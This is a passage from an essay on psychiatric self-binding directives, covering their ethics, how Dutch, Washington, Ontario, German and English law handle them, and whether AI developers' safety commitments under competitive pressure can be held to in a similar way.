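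| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Loss of rights or respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or using a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Most supporters gave the same reason P. did. One supporter, who already gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Many opponents worried about practical problems, such as a plan going out of date. Others thought their decisions still counted when they were unwell, and one wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human."

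Another opponent described being happy and productive while manic, and expected that a psychiatrist would push for a directive covering mania as well as depression. This person sees mania as part of their real life, so doctors could not appeal to authenticity to justify overriding them. This supports letting people like P sign directives without pressuring anyone else to do so.

Supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained under mental health law (36 per cent compared with 25 per cent). But fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, even counting carers, and people interested in advance planning were probably more likely to respond. Most of those who gave reasons were white British women, and many had degrees.

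The question was also about advance plans in general and did not mention forced admission, so someone could have said yes to protect a plan to stay at home. The 77 per cent figure may therefore overstate support for an arrangement like P's, though hundreds of people with the illness explained why they thought a plan should still apply after they stopped agreeing with it.

Potthoff and colleagues' interviews suggest that the kind of treatment matters too. Patients and family members tended to see early admission as help, even when it was involuntary, but were more critical of early forced medication. So P's consent to admission should not count as consent to forced medication.

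### When the refuser still has capacity

Suppose the doctors assess P when his bag is packed for the trip and find that he can still make the decision. Gergel and Owen hold that the doctors must then let him go, and that he may cancel the directive. This protects his freedom, but the directive may fail in the first days of an episode, when he most wants it to work.

Bielby's *Ulysses arrangements in psychiatric treatment* uses the term "competence-insensitive" for arrangements that would bind P even while he is competent. Such arrangements conflict with a right to second thoughts, which the philosopher Jennifer Radden took up in a 1994 paper on revoking decisions over one's own future. Other patients may agree to an operation in March and refuse it in April, wisely or not. A competence-insensitive directive would take that freedom from P while he was still able to use it. Even in contract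 law, which usually holds people to agreements they regret, *Binding Future Selves* (2014) notes that courts have second-guessed that rule on certain matters of great personal significance.

In *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (2019), Standing and Lawlor defend overruling some patients who still have capacity. These patients have severe episodic illnesses, have relapsed before, and are now "spiralling", meaning that symptoms have returned but a full relapse has not yet begun. Standing and Lawlor argue that capacity comes in degrees. A patient may be above the legal threshold both when signing a directive and when later refusing treatment, but further above it when signing. Doctors could compare the two levels or set a higher threshold for someone who has signed a directive. Standing and Lawlor would also ask which decision better fits what the person finds meaningful in life.

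They compare the spiralling patient to a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A passer-by who has no way to warn him may stop him, find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him go if he does. In the same way, doctors who can't tell whether a patient is spiralling or has really changed their mind may intervene temporarily. Ulysses' crew could have told him he was free to go back if he still wanted the Sirens once he could no longer hear them.

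But the passer-by needs only a minute, while P could spend weeks on a ward, and he cannot get those weeks back if he really has changed his mind. The argument from degrees also has a problem, because everyone's judgment varies with tiredness, pain and fear, and doctors do not usually let a patient's decisions on their best day overrule those made on other days. Standing and Lawlor could reply that P chose the higher threshold for himself after repeated relapses. That makes his case stronger than most, but the dispute is about whether his earlier choice should bind him.

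An advance request is weaker still when the treatment may not help. Lundahl and colleagues found that some people in Stockholm with borderline personality disorder, which involves rapid changes of emotion and impulses to self-harm, would accept admission to hospital only if it was compulsory, because they feared they would otherwise give in to suicidal impulses. These patients generally have capacity when they ask, and most still have it during a crisis. A patient could become "a prisoner of her previous self" if doctors detained her because of what she had said earlier.

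The benefits of detention are also doubtful. Several clinical guidelines advise against keeping these patients in hospital for more than a few days, and taking decisions away from them may leave them less able to cope with the next crisis. Doctors may still prefer to detain a patient because the authorities will ask questions if she leaves and kills herself, but this may protect the doctor more than the patient.

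Even if a patient had agreed to compulsory care in advance, Lundahl and colleagues would allow it only if there was good reason to believe that she lacked capacity and that the care would benefit her. They confine their conclusion to borderline personality disorder and accept that self-binding may be defensible for illnesses that can take away capacity, such as mania. By their standard, though, the doctors could not admit P while he still had capacity. The doctors would also need some evidence that early admission helps him. Gergel and Owen think early admission might make episodes shorter and milder, but for now the main evidence is P's own experience.

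The later decision can also be the better informed one. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, consider people who agree, before receiving a brain implant in a trial, that surgeons will remove it when the trial ends. By then, some depend on the implant and feel that it belongs to them. One woman had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. After surgeons removed it against her will, she said she had lost "a part of me".

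Participants signing the consent form cannot learn from any explanation what it will be like to live with the device and then lose it. Zhao and Lin argue that a change in someone's preferences is not in itself a sign of reduced autonomy, and that earlier consent should not automatically override what a person with capacity wants now. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* also recognises that participants who leave a study may refuse to have the device removed. Zhao and Lin would make an exception if keeping the device posed a serious medical risk that doctors could not manage.

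P's case differs because he signed after long experience of both mania and compulsory treatment. He asked for his directive to protect himself, and his refusal repeats what he has said at the start of earlier episodes. The implant participant accepted removal as a term of the study, and her refusal draws on something she has learned since signing. New clinical information could still come up in P's case, and Gergel and Owen would let doctors depart from a directive if such information justified a different treatment.

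### Conditions for an override

The UN committee would not accept an override on any terms, and Davis, Standing and Lawlor would sometimes accept one without the fourth condition below. Most of the other writers would accept one if:

1. The signer had capacity when signing, understood what they were agreeing to and was not under pressure.
2. The signer knew from experience what the crisis and the treatment were like.
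3. The directive describes the warning signs and the treatment, and nothing important has come to light since that would change the plan.
4. An assessor finds that the signer has now lost the capacity to make this decision. A change of mind is not enough.
5. The refusal conflicts with lasting values that the signer is likely to return to.
6. The treatment is likely to prevent harm serious enough to justify using force.
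7. The override is temporary, and the signer can change or cancel the directive whenever they have capacity.

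## How are psychiatric self-binding directives triggered, revoked and carried out?

Even if P's doctors would be right to follow his directive, someone has to notice that he is becoming ill, decide that the directive applies and get him into hospital. The Netherlands is one of the few countries whose law sets out how to do this. Before that law existed, Dutch patients could carry a crisis card recording what they had agreed with relatives and clinicians, but they could withdraw their agreement at any moment, so the card gave nobody legal grounds to overrule a refusal. An act published in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (2006), therefore allowed hospitals to admit and treat unwilling patients who had agreed to this while they had capacity. It took effect in 2008, and the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act replaced it in 2020.

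### Signing a directive in the Netherlands

Under the 2020 Act, anyone aged 16 or over can make a self-binding directive if they can reasonably weigh their own interests in the matter. If P lived in the Netherlands, he would write his with the clinician responsible for his care, and a relative or an independent patient advocate could help him. The directive would have to state:

- the circumstances in which he must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm
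- what care he may receive, and the longest time it may be compulsory
- the circumstances in which the compulsory care ends
- how long the directive itself stays valid
- which relatives or friends the clinicians should contact.

An independent doctor, or another expert from an approved category, then certifies that P has capacity. P, his clinician and the hospital's medical director all sign, and the public prosecutor and the care provider receive copies.

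The Act leaves the wording of the trigger to P and his clinician, so they could list his fast speech and his "bible-bashing". The wording matters a great deal later. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) includes a Dutch psychologist's description of a directive that called for immediate admission and treatment with a named drug if the patient developed manic symptoms or cut back her medicine. Another patient's directive said that a bit of excitement was still acceptable, but she admitted that it was hard to tell when normal excitement had turned into the start of mania.

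### From the warning signs to a court order

When P starts packing for his trip, his clinician needs more than the directive to admit him. The clinician, the medical director, the police or the local council can ask the public prosecutor to seek a court order for compulsory care. The prosecutor appoints a medical director to prepare the case, and the medical director arranges for a psychiatrist to examine P.

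This psychiatrist must be independent of the care provider and must not have treated P within the past year. This guards against a doctor who has already made up their mind, but it also excludes the psychiatrists who know best what P is like when he is well. To partly make up for this, the Act requires that the psychiatrist receive the directive and, if possible, talk to P's clinician or family doctor. The psychiatrist's certificate describes P's symptoms, how they lead to serious harm and what care would prevent it.

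The prosecutor has up to four weeks to decide whether to go to court. The judge must rule on a request based on a self-binding directive within three working days of receiving it, compared with three weeks for an ordinary request. The patient has a lawyer and speaks to the judge in person, at his own home if necessary, unless he is unable or unwilling to speak. Neither side can appeal against the ruling.

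The judge must find that P's disorder is leading to serious harm or a considerable risk of it, that there is no voluntary or less burdensome alternative, and that the compulsory care is proportionate and likely to work. The same criteria apply to patients who have never signed a directive. According to the Dutch government's explanatory memorandum for a draft reform, *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, the judge also checks whether the circumstances described in the directive have occurred.

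On this account, the directive adds a condition for compulsory care without removing any. This is a problem for P, who wants his doctors to act before he meets the ordinary threshold. Some Dutch clinicians believe that a directive lowers that threshold, and one psychiatrist told van Melle and colleagues that a patient's directive would allow treatment before he met the serious-harm criterion. The Act's wording gives little support for this view, although a directive describing how P's earlier episodes unfolded could help persuade a judge that the risk was already considerable.

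Capacity also matters less under the Act than many ethicists would like. An expert must certify it when the patient signs the directive, but it is not among the criteria the judge applies when the patient later refuses treatment. Under a separate general rule, however, clinicians must honour the wishes of a patient who can still weigh their interests, unless the patient's life is in immediate danger or there is a considerable risk of serious harm to others.

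If the judge approves the request, compulsory care can last up to six months under a first order, but the directive can set a shorter maximum. The earlier Dutch rules allowed six weeks. When the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, debated those rules, one member asked how often six weeks would be too short, and how often a patient would need admission too urgently to wait five days for a ruling.

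### Waiting for permission

A manic or psychotic episode can develop within days, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, reports that legal authorisation in the Netherlands can take more than four weeks. The three-day limit on the judge does not apply while the case is still with the prosecutor, and it is not always met. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose order did not come within three days, even though everyone, including the court, agreed that care had to start at once.

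If P gets worse in the meantime, the local mayor can order emergency care for up to three days, but only if serious harm is imminent. P wrote his directive to avoid this kind of late, unplanned intervention. The government acknowledges in its memorandum that this happens. It adds that clinicians often apply for an ordinary order or an emergency measure as a precaution, because the Act does not fully spell out the procedure for directives.

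The draft reform would give directives their own procedure. P's clinician would alert the medical director, and an independent psychiatrist would certify whether there was a risk of serious harm and whether the circumstances described in the directive had occurred. The prosecutor would then have to file a request with the court without delay. Once it was filed, the clinician could start compulsory care before the ruling, but only in the forms the directive allowed. If the judge had not ruled within three working days, this temporary care would have to stop.

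This would put P in hospital sooner, but his clinician could use force for a few days before a judge had heard him. Van Melle and colleagues instead favour keeping the hearing before any use of force. P's psychiatrist and a person he trusts would apply together, and the judge would hear P and decide within 24 hours. Neither change looks imminent, since the reform does not appear in *Wetgeving in te dienen bij de Tweede Kamer*, the Dutch health ministry's list of bills due in parliament between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.

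### Taking it back

A directive that the signer can revoke at any time, like the Dutch crisis card, cannot bind him if he wants to get out of it, but it can still influence him. A clinician can show the signer what he wrote when he was well, and he may then agree to go to hospital.

The usual alternative is to let signers revoke only while they have capacity. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies this rule to advance refusals of treatment, and the withdrawal need not be in writing. This lets people change their minds, as long as someone can tell whether they have capacity. Potthoff and colleagues' interviewees in Germany pointed out that assessors could get this wrong after a crisis as well as during one. They might let a patient who is still ill cancel the directive, or hold a recovered patient to it.

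Dutch law is stricter. P can change or withdraw his directive before it expires, but the rules for signing apply to withdrawal too. Read literally, those rules require a new capacity certificate and the signatures of his clinician and the medical director, even if he is well. The article on withdrawal doesn't cover what happens if one of them refuses to sign. P's best protection may be to set an early expiry date, so that the directive lapses unless he renews it.

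Washington State's statute on mental health advance directives lets people decide, when they sign, whether they will be able to revoke while incapacitated. Those who don't choose that option must wait until their capacity returns. People with capacity can always revoke in writing. This choice allows for the fact that some signers may want a record of preferences they can drop at any time, while others, like P, may want the directive to bind them while they are incapacitated.

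Washington's binding version limits the hospital's power over P, though. If P had chosen it and agreed in advance to go into hospital, staff could admit him over his refusal only after two professionals had found that he lacked capacity. A clinician at the hospital would also have to record that no less restrictive option would work. If P had appointed an agent, the agent would have to consent as well. P could immediately ask a court to release him, and the hospital could keep him under the directive for no more than 14 days.

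He could also leave sooner, because a Washington directive can get a reluctant patient admitted but can't keep him there if he is determined to leave. If a patient asks to be discharged and also does something that shows they want to go, such as walking to the door, the hospital must discharge them and may not restrain them. The hospital can still seek to detain them under the state's ordinary commitment law.

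Ontario's Substitute Decisions Act goes furthest. It lets people give someone they trust a power of attorney for personal care. This person, called the attorney, need not be a lawyer. People can add provisions that allow the attorney to use necessary and reasonable force to take them to a place of treatment, and to have them admitted, detained and restrained there. These documents are often called Ulysses agreements.

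Because the powers are so strong, the safeguards apply from the start. The signer must state on an official form that they understand the provisions and how hard it will be to revoke them. Within 30 days of signing, a qualified capacity assessor must examine the signer, certify that they understood this, and give the facts behind that opinion. To revoke the document, the signer needs a new assessment, made no more than 30 days beforehand, that finds them capable of personal care.

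Signers in Ontario can also give up their right to ask the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal, to review a finding that they are incapable. This stops P from delaying treatment with an application he would later regret. But it also removes an outside check when a mistaken finding would do the most harm. If his doctors mistook a real change of mind for mania, he would have given up the simplest way to show they were wrong.

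| Place | Check at signing | What must happen before the signer is held | How the signer can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Independent capacity certificate and three signatures | Psychiatrist's certificate and a judge's order | Same steps as for signing |
| Washington State | Witnesses, but no expert assessment | Two professionals find incapacity; any agent consents | With capacity, or at any time if the signer chose this |
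| Ontario | Capacity assessment within 30 days | A finding of incapacity and the attorney's consent | Only after a new capacity assessment |

### Who carries it out, and who can refuse

Each system relies on a different enforcer. In the Netherlands, the judge makes the final decision, so P gets a court hearing of his objection but has to wait for it. In Ontario, the attorney can act quickly and probably knows P well, but may be a frightened or exhausted relative. The attorney's consent makes treatment lawful but doesn't oblige any doctor to provide it. Washington leaves most of the decision to the hospital's staff, who may be strangers to P.

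Clinicians can also decline to follow parts of a directive. In Washington, they need not follow a part if the treatment is unavailable, if following it would break the law or fall below accepted standards of care, or if following it in an emergency would endanger someone's life or health. Van Melle and colleagues likewise recommend that clinicians follow a directive unless doing so would break the law or professional standards. One man they interviewed had asked in his directive for biperiden, a drug that eases the side effects of antipsychotics, instead of an antipsychotic. His psychiatrists gave him the antipsychotic, probably because biperiden does not treat psychosis. The man believed they were trying to save money, and said that after twenty years he was done with psychiatrists.

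In Germany, patients can reliably use an advance directive to refuse a treatment, but not to ensure that they receive one they later resist. Advance directives are legally binding there for mental as well as physical illness, and professionals may not override them just because they think the patient would be better off. But any treatment that a patient currently resists must meet the legal criteria for involuntary treatment, whatever the patient wrote beforehand. According to Scholten and colleagues, patients therefore cannot tell professionals to treat them by force on terms they have set themselves.

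The Mental Health Act 2025 moves England and Wales in a similar direction by introducing advance choice documents, in which people with capacity set out what they want if they later become seriously ill. Health services will have to tell people about the documents and help them write one, and clinicians will have to take the contents into account. If a patient has validly refused a medicine in advance, clinicians will normally need a compelling reason to give it anyway. The government expects to phase in the Act over about ten years.

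P could use an advance choice document to describe his warning signs and ask for early admission. He could not bind himself to be admitted, because two doctors and a specially approved professional, usually a social worker, would still have to agree that he met the criteria for detention. The 2025 Act also tightens those criteria to require a risk of serious harm, which may make early admission harder to justify. Before the Act, a group of researchers proposed approximating self-binding by using an advance document to request an assessment for detention as soon as certain symptoms appeared. An advance choice document could include the same request.

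A court can also stop the state from setting directives aside. *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003) concerned Nancy Hargrave, who had paranoid schizophrenia and had been involuntarily hospitalized several times. Vermont allowed adults to leave binding instructions for when they could no longer make their own medical decisions. In 1999, Hargrave left instructions refusing all psychiatric medication.

But a Vermont statute passed the year before had created an exception for people detained in psychiatric hospitals and prisoners with a mental illness. A court had to follow their instructions for 45 days. If they had not improved significantly by then, it could order staff to medicate them anyway. No such procedure applied to people with other illnesses.

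Hargrave sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that the exception violated the Americans with Disabilities Act by discriminating against people with mental illness. Vermont argued that it could treat detained patients differently because they were dangerous. The judges replied that the state detains some people only because they are a danger to themselves, and that others may no longer be dangerous by the time the state wants to override their instructions. They upheld an order barring Vermont from using the exception.

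The ruling required officials to follow Hargrave's earlier decision even though they thought they knew better. But her directive prevented treatment, while P's would impose it. A state can comply with the ruling by giving everyone's refusals the same force, without letting anyone consent in advance to detention. In Germany, England and Vermont, the law has more readily enforced a patient's earlier refusal against doctors than earlier consent against the patient.

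### How directives fare in practice

Few Dutch patients have made self-binding directives, and clinicians rarely give compulsory care based on one. Van Melle and colleagues approached psychiatrists at four large institutions and, despite considerable effort, could interview only seven patients with directives. They also interviewed 13 professionals and a policy expert. Several of the psychiatrists had written directives with no more than four patients. One patient was shocked to learn how long the option had existed, because staff had presented it as new.

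Patients also seldom use a less demanding Dutch option, a plan written with family or friends to avoid compulsory care. According to the government's memorandum, such plans featured in only 856 of the 15,239 court orders for compulsory care issued in 2022, or about 6 per cent. The low uptake of self-binding directives may therefore be due more to the effort of planning than to fear of being bound. The people interviewed blamed a lack of time, support and knowledge among professionals, and some thought that many patients had too little insight into their illness to write one.

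A signed directive can also fail because nobody reads it or acts on it. One woman's directive asked for medication as soon as she was admitted, but the team that treated her outside hospital didn't tell the ward about it for a week. Another woman's sister, who had seen her become ill before, rang to warn that it was happening again. Staff said they had seen the woman the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

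A directive can also be hard to carry out for reasons outside the document, such as a lack of psychiatric beds. Scholten and colleagues cite 2021 figures of 1.30 beds per 1,000 people in Germany, 0.79 in the Netherlands and 0.34 in the United Kingdom. Worries about finding a bed were more prominent in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom than in Germany. Admitting P early could also mean turning away someone who is already more seriously ill.

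The interviews also suggest benefits. The Dutch policy expert said merely having a directive had given some people enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. A psychologist said one patient's hospital stay and recovery could take twice as long when medication started late, and that her directive had helped her get it sooner. Another patient said having her own plan made her feel "less small" than having the institution impose treatment on her.

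Scholten and colleagues found similar hopes and complaints in all three countries. Patients, relatives and professionals worried about poor communication, unclear instructions and pressure from family or doctors during drafting. They seldom raised the philosophers' concerns about personal identity or outdated consent. Van Melle and colleagues take this to suggest that such concerns don't apply in practice, but their interviews can't establish that. They recruited patients who had chosen to sign, largely through professionals with experience of directives. Anyone who had decided against a directive, perhaps because they feared losing the right to change their mind, would not have been in the study. Participants in Germany and the United Kingdom were judging an arrangement that their law did not offer.

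Stronger evidence exists for ordinary psychiatric advance directives. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial at seven French mental health facilities. All 394 participants had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder and had been compulsorily admitted to hospital within the past year. Everyone received information about directives and could write one. The researchers randomly assigned 196 participants to work on theirs with a peer worker, someone who had experienced mental illness and was trained to support others. The other 198 had no peer worker.

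Over the next 12 months, 27.0 per cent of the people with a peer worker had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the others, or about one fewer person for every eight offered the help. The peer-worker group also had slightly milder symptoms and scored higher on measures of empowerment and recovery. The two groups did not differ significantly in total admissions, quality of life or relationship with their clinicians. Both groups could write a directive, so the trial mainly tested the peer workers' help, which may have mattered as much as the directive itself.

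Trials of ordinary directives, such as this French one, do not test self-binding directives. The French participants recorded their preferences but did not authorise anyone to overrule a later refusal. Fewer compulsory admissions was a good result in France, but P is asking for a compulsory admission and would consider it a failure if his doctors left him at home. A trial of directives like his would therefore need to record whether patients were admitted early enough, how long they stayed, what they lost during the episode, and whether they still endorsed the directive once they were well.

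## Is a company under competitive pressure like a patient in crisis?

Most writers on self-binding would let P's doctors overrule him once mania had taken away his capacity to decide. If an AI developer's leaders conclude, with a rival close behind, that their pause commitment no longer makes sense, they are not manic and can still explain what they promised, what the dangers are and why they want to drop it. Whether anyone may hold them to the commitment depends on how far the conditions for overruling P apply to a company.

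### What the company knew when it signed

A developer can easily meet the condition that the signer had capacity and understood the agreement, because its board can take advice and spend months on the text. It is more doubtful that developers were free from pressure when they made their commitments. They wrote their frameworks while already competing, and sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at an international summit, where people would have noticed a refusal. A company that promises partly to look responsible may not have thought hard about keeping the promise.

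P also knows from about twenty hospital stays what he is agreeing to. But when Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train models it could not make safe, no developer had ever had to keep such a promise. Its leaders were much like the young Schelling, who decided about his blankets while he was still warm. Developers have since learned more. OpenAI, for example, has now had to deal with a model that might have Critical cyber capabilities, so a commitment it wrote today would be better informed than the one it wrote in April 2025.

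The condition that nothing important has come to light since signing is harder to apply. P's episodes resemble one another, so he can list the signs in advance. But new AI models have abilities nobody has tested before, and something important has nearly always changed by the time one arrives. If read literally, this condition would release developers from almost every commitment.

A better version would allow only the exceptions that the commitment's writers would have made, as Schelling's smoker would have made one for terminal illness. The writers would probably have excused a company that discovered its test for bioweapons skills was faulty. Anthropic's 2023 promise applied regardless of what other companies did, so its writers could hardly have excused the company because a rival was about to release a similar model.

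### Leaders who still have capacity

A company under competitive pressure plainly doesn't meet the condition of having lost decision-making capacity, so addiction is a closer comparison than mania. Clinicians generally regard people with substance use disorders as competent, even though these patients struggle to resist cravings. Lundahl and colleagues note that writers have long proposed Ulysses contracts for them too.

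Lundahl and colleagues would not let doctors detain a competent patient based on her earlier request, because taking away her freedom shows serious disrespect for her autonomy and dignity. This reason is much weaker for a company. Delaying a model may lose a developer money and perhaps its lead, but it doesn't involve confining or medicating anyone.

Some defenders of Ulysses contracts say that a patient's refusal isn't free because brain processes govern her choices. Lundahl and colleagues reply that this would be true of everyone, and would justify forcing treatment on healthy people. A similar objection applies to overriding a company's decisions because it made them under competitive pressure. All companies compete, and nobody wants to cancel every decision they make while competing. Pressure could justify overriding a company's later judgment, as incapacity does in P's case, only if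 it distorted judgments about rare, catastrophic risks in particular, and in a direction that people could predict beforehand.

### What schedule pressure did at NASA

The best-known evidence comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. It broke apart because the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets, failed. A presidential commission blamed managers for putting the schedule before safety and breaking rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study what she took to be a case of misconduct, but changed her mind after reading the original records. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, reports that NASA's managers had followed all the agency's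 rules for launch decisions.

She found that the engineers' idea of acceptable risk had shifted gradually. They had expected no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, they analysed it, concluded that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and judged the boosters safe to fly. That decision became a precedent for the next one. By the middle of 1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, and because the erosion matched the engineers' predictions, they took it as a sign that they understood the joint. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

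Commercial pressure helped keep the space shuttle flying while the rings in its boosters were eroding. NASA had won support for the shuttle by telling Congress that frequent flights would largely pay for it. The engineers knew without being told that the schedule mattered. As long as their figures showed that the boosters were safe, they could not interrupt flights to find out what was causing the erosion.

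On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, heard that the night would be unusually cold. They hurried to prepare their case, because a decision before 12:30 a.m. would save NASA the cost of draining the fuel tank. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which had also had the worst damage. But their charts also showed problems at 75°F, and some of their data suggested that the rings would hold at 30°F.

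NASA managers attacked the analysis over the phone. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and the most senior NASA manager on the call began listing the people he would need to phone to cancel the launch. But four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation. Nobody spoke when NASA asked whether anyone had more to say, and Challenger took off at a temperature of 36°F.

Everyone on the call before the Challenger launch would have passed a mental capacity assessment. Part of the trouble was that NASA demanded figures from engineers who wanted to stop a launch as well as from those who wanted to go ahead. Vaughan thinks, with hindsight, that the engineers' concerns and hunches should have been enough to stop this one. A developer would repeat the error if it promised to show that a model was safe before releasing it, then asked worried staff to show that it was dangerous.

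Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster was a mistake any organisation could make. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the investigation, in which she took part, reached similar findings. But two disasters can't show how often pressure leads organisations to make bad decisions, and Vaughan notes that the same managers and engineers had cancelled launches many times before Challenger.

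### Disasters that didn't happen

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses, in which luck helps to prevent a disaster, than from obvious failures. A later abstract by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, reports that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later dangers and take more risks.

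Suppose a developer has released ten powerful models without a catastrophe. Its leaders may conclude that their thresholds were too cautious. If each release had carried a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the chance of ten releases without one would have been about 90 per cent. If the risk had been 1 in 20, it would have been about 60 per cent. The developer's record is therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, but it may feel like much stronger evidence to people who lived through it.

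This error isn't inevitable. Design World describes a study of problems during NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010, which found that the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. P cannot prevent mania by running his household well, but a company's leaders can reduce the distortion. They may then argue that their judgment deserves more trust than NASA's did.

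Evidence about AI developers' judgment is less direct. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. By the stricter of two measures, the companies' own accounts did not identify 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Vaughan's research could explain why a company loses track of changes, since people in specialised jobs rarely see the whole. But Zhu points out that it would not predict that companies fail to report weakenings more often than strengthenings.

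Competition could explain the tilt towards weaker commitments, but companies could also have honestly concluded that their first drafts promised too much. The figures also depend on judgments about what counts as weaker. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu was the only human to check it.

### What people learn later

Later decision-makers also know things that earlier ones could not. Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy without having seen the models it would apply to. Decision-makers there now have test results, records of attempted misuse and experience of which safeguards fail. Anthropic says that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid, a conclusion it reached by trying them.

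Challenger shows why the earlier judgment shouldn't always be preferred. The newest information that night, the cold forecast, was a reason to stop, while years of earlier decisions favored launching. The participants also kept to their usual procedures in a new situation, and Vaughan compares them to firefighters who will not drop their tools when they need to run.

The case therefore gives a reason to distrust one kind of later judgment, the decision to accept more risk when stopping is expensive. A developer that discovers a new danger should be free to stop sooner than it promised, just as P may go into hospital before his directive requires it.

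When a company's leaders say the danger is smaller than they thought, they usually have both the evidence and a motive to misread it. An earlier board that set a fixed rule had less of that motive but could not examine the evidence. Its rule might hold back a safe model, but if the current leaders decide, they might release a dangerous one.

### A better-placed decision-maker

Political philosophers have argued over a similar problem in constitutions, which limit what later majorities may do. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out the objections of Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who rejects the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses. Ulysses has reason to trust his clear-headed self over his enchanted one. But members of a later parliament have clear heads and disagree in good faith with the people who wrote the constitution, and Waldron sees no reason to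 treat the earlier majority's opinion as the community's real one.

A developer's board can reverse a commitment without any director's judgment being impaired. Suppose its directors voted five to four for a strict pause commitment in 2023 and five to four against it in 2026. The result may have changed only because one director retired. Calling the 2023 vote the company's true judgment would mean taking a side in the dispute.

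Waldron also objects that Ulysses gave his crew precise orders, while judges have to interpret abstract principles. They use their own judgment to do so, which means the earlier decision no longer settles the matter. The same objection applies to promises like OpenAI's to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. If an outside body decided what that phrase required, it would be making much of the decision itself.

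Kis accepts both differences but denies that they rule out self-binding. In his view, even a community whose members all stay rational may bind itself to a procedure because that procedure is more likely to produce correct decisions. He gives the example of honest legislators who think a popular law is wrong but may vote for it anyway, believing that if they lost the next election, their opponents would do more damage. Kis says this belief may be self-deception, but sometimes it isn't, and then they may be justified in voting for the law.

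AI developers use similar reasoning when they say that pausing would leave the field to less careful companies. Kis's answer is to give certain decisions to people who don't face that incentive. Courts can protect individual rights because judges don't need to win elections. He limits this to questions of principle, where a mistake wrongs particular people, and leaves ordinary policy to legislators.

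On this account, predictable distortion can partly replace incapacity as a reason to override someone's judgment. Even if a chief executive can still reason, it is enough to show that someone else is better placed to judge whether a model is safe, because that person loses nothing if the answer is no. That person must also be well informed. Kis defends parliaments over referendums partly because representatives have more time and reason to inform themselves, and a disinterested outsider who could not see the test results would fail by that standard.

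The argument also changes what the company binds itself to. P wants doctors to carry out a decision he has already made. A company that followed Kis would let someone else decide when the time came, but would keep some power to overrule or replace them. Kis thinks amending a constitution should be quite difficult but never impossible.

*Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005), another reply to Waldron, defends charters of rights by comparing them to the common law, which judges develop over time. Developers' frameworks also develop through interpretation and amendment, but the company they restrain does most of the interpreting.

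### Whose commitment is it?

Jon Elster, who made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding, later doubted that it applied to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits the change partly to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that political actors only ever want to bind other people. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding. He adds that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. Elsewhere, Elster warns that treating a group as one large individual can be very misleading.

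His reason is that a person usually has some ability to plan for their life as a whole and restrain their impulses, while a society contains only rival groups, none of which has a special claim to speak for everyone. Companies resemble societies in this respect. A company may have a strict safety framework because cautious staff prevailed over colleagues who wanted to release models faster. The framework also binds later executives and investors who had no part in writing it.

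Seip's remark is somewhat relevant to Anthropic's current policy, which recommends limits for the whole industry that Anthropic will not accept alone. But those limits would also apply to Anthropic if everyone adopted them, so the company isn't trying to bind only its rivals.

The comparison with Ulysses fits better when one person controls the company. Elster quotes Spinoza's description of kings who told their judges to ignore any illegal command, even one from the king. The same man gives both the instruction to the judges and the command they must ignore. A founder with a controlling stake could bind himself in this way.

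Elster also doubted that constitutions could bind societies at all, since nobody outside a society can force it to follow its constitution. This worry applies less to companies, which are subject to courts and governments they do not control.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) gives a reason to hold a company to its word even after its leaders have changed. Pettit argues that a company counts as an agent because it has procedures for forming aims and acting on them in varied circumstances, and these procedures survive changes of personnel. Its members follow them whether or not they agree with every result. New executives therefore take over a company that already has debts, contracts and public commitments. They can't reject the commitments merely because someone else made them, any more than they could reject the debts.

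Pettit also explains how a group can commit itself. Someone who only reports an intention to help you, and then doesn't help, can say that they misread their own mind or have since changed it. A company can't say it misread its own mind, because its authorised statements settle what it intends rather than describe an existing intention. When it pledges to do something, it also gives up the excuse that it changed its mind, in return for the trust it gains.

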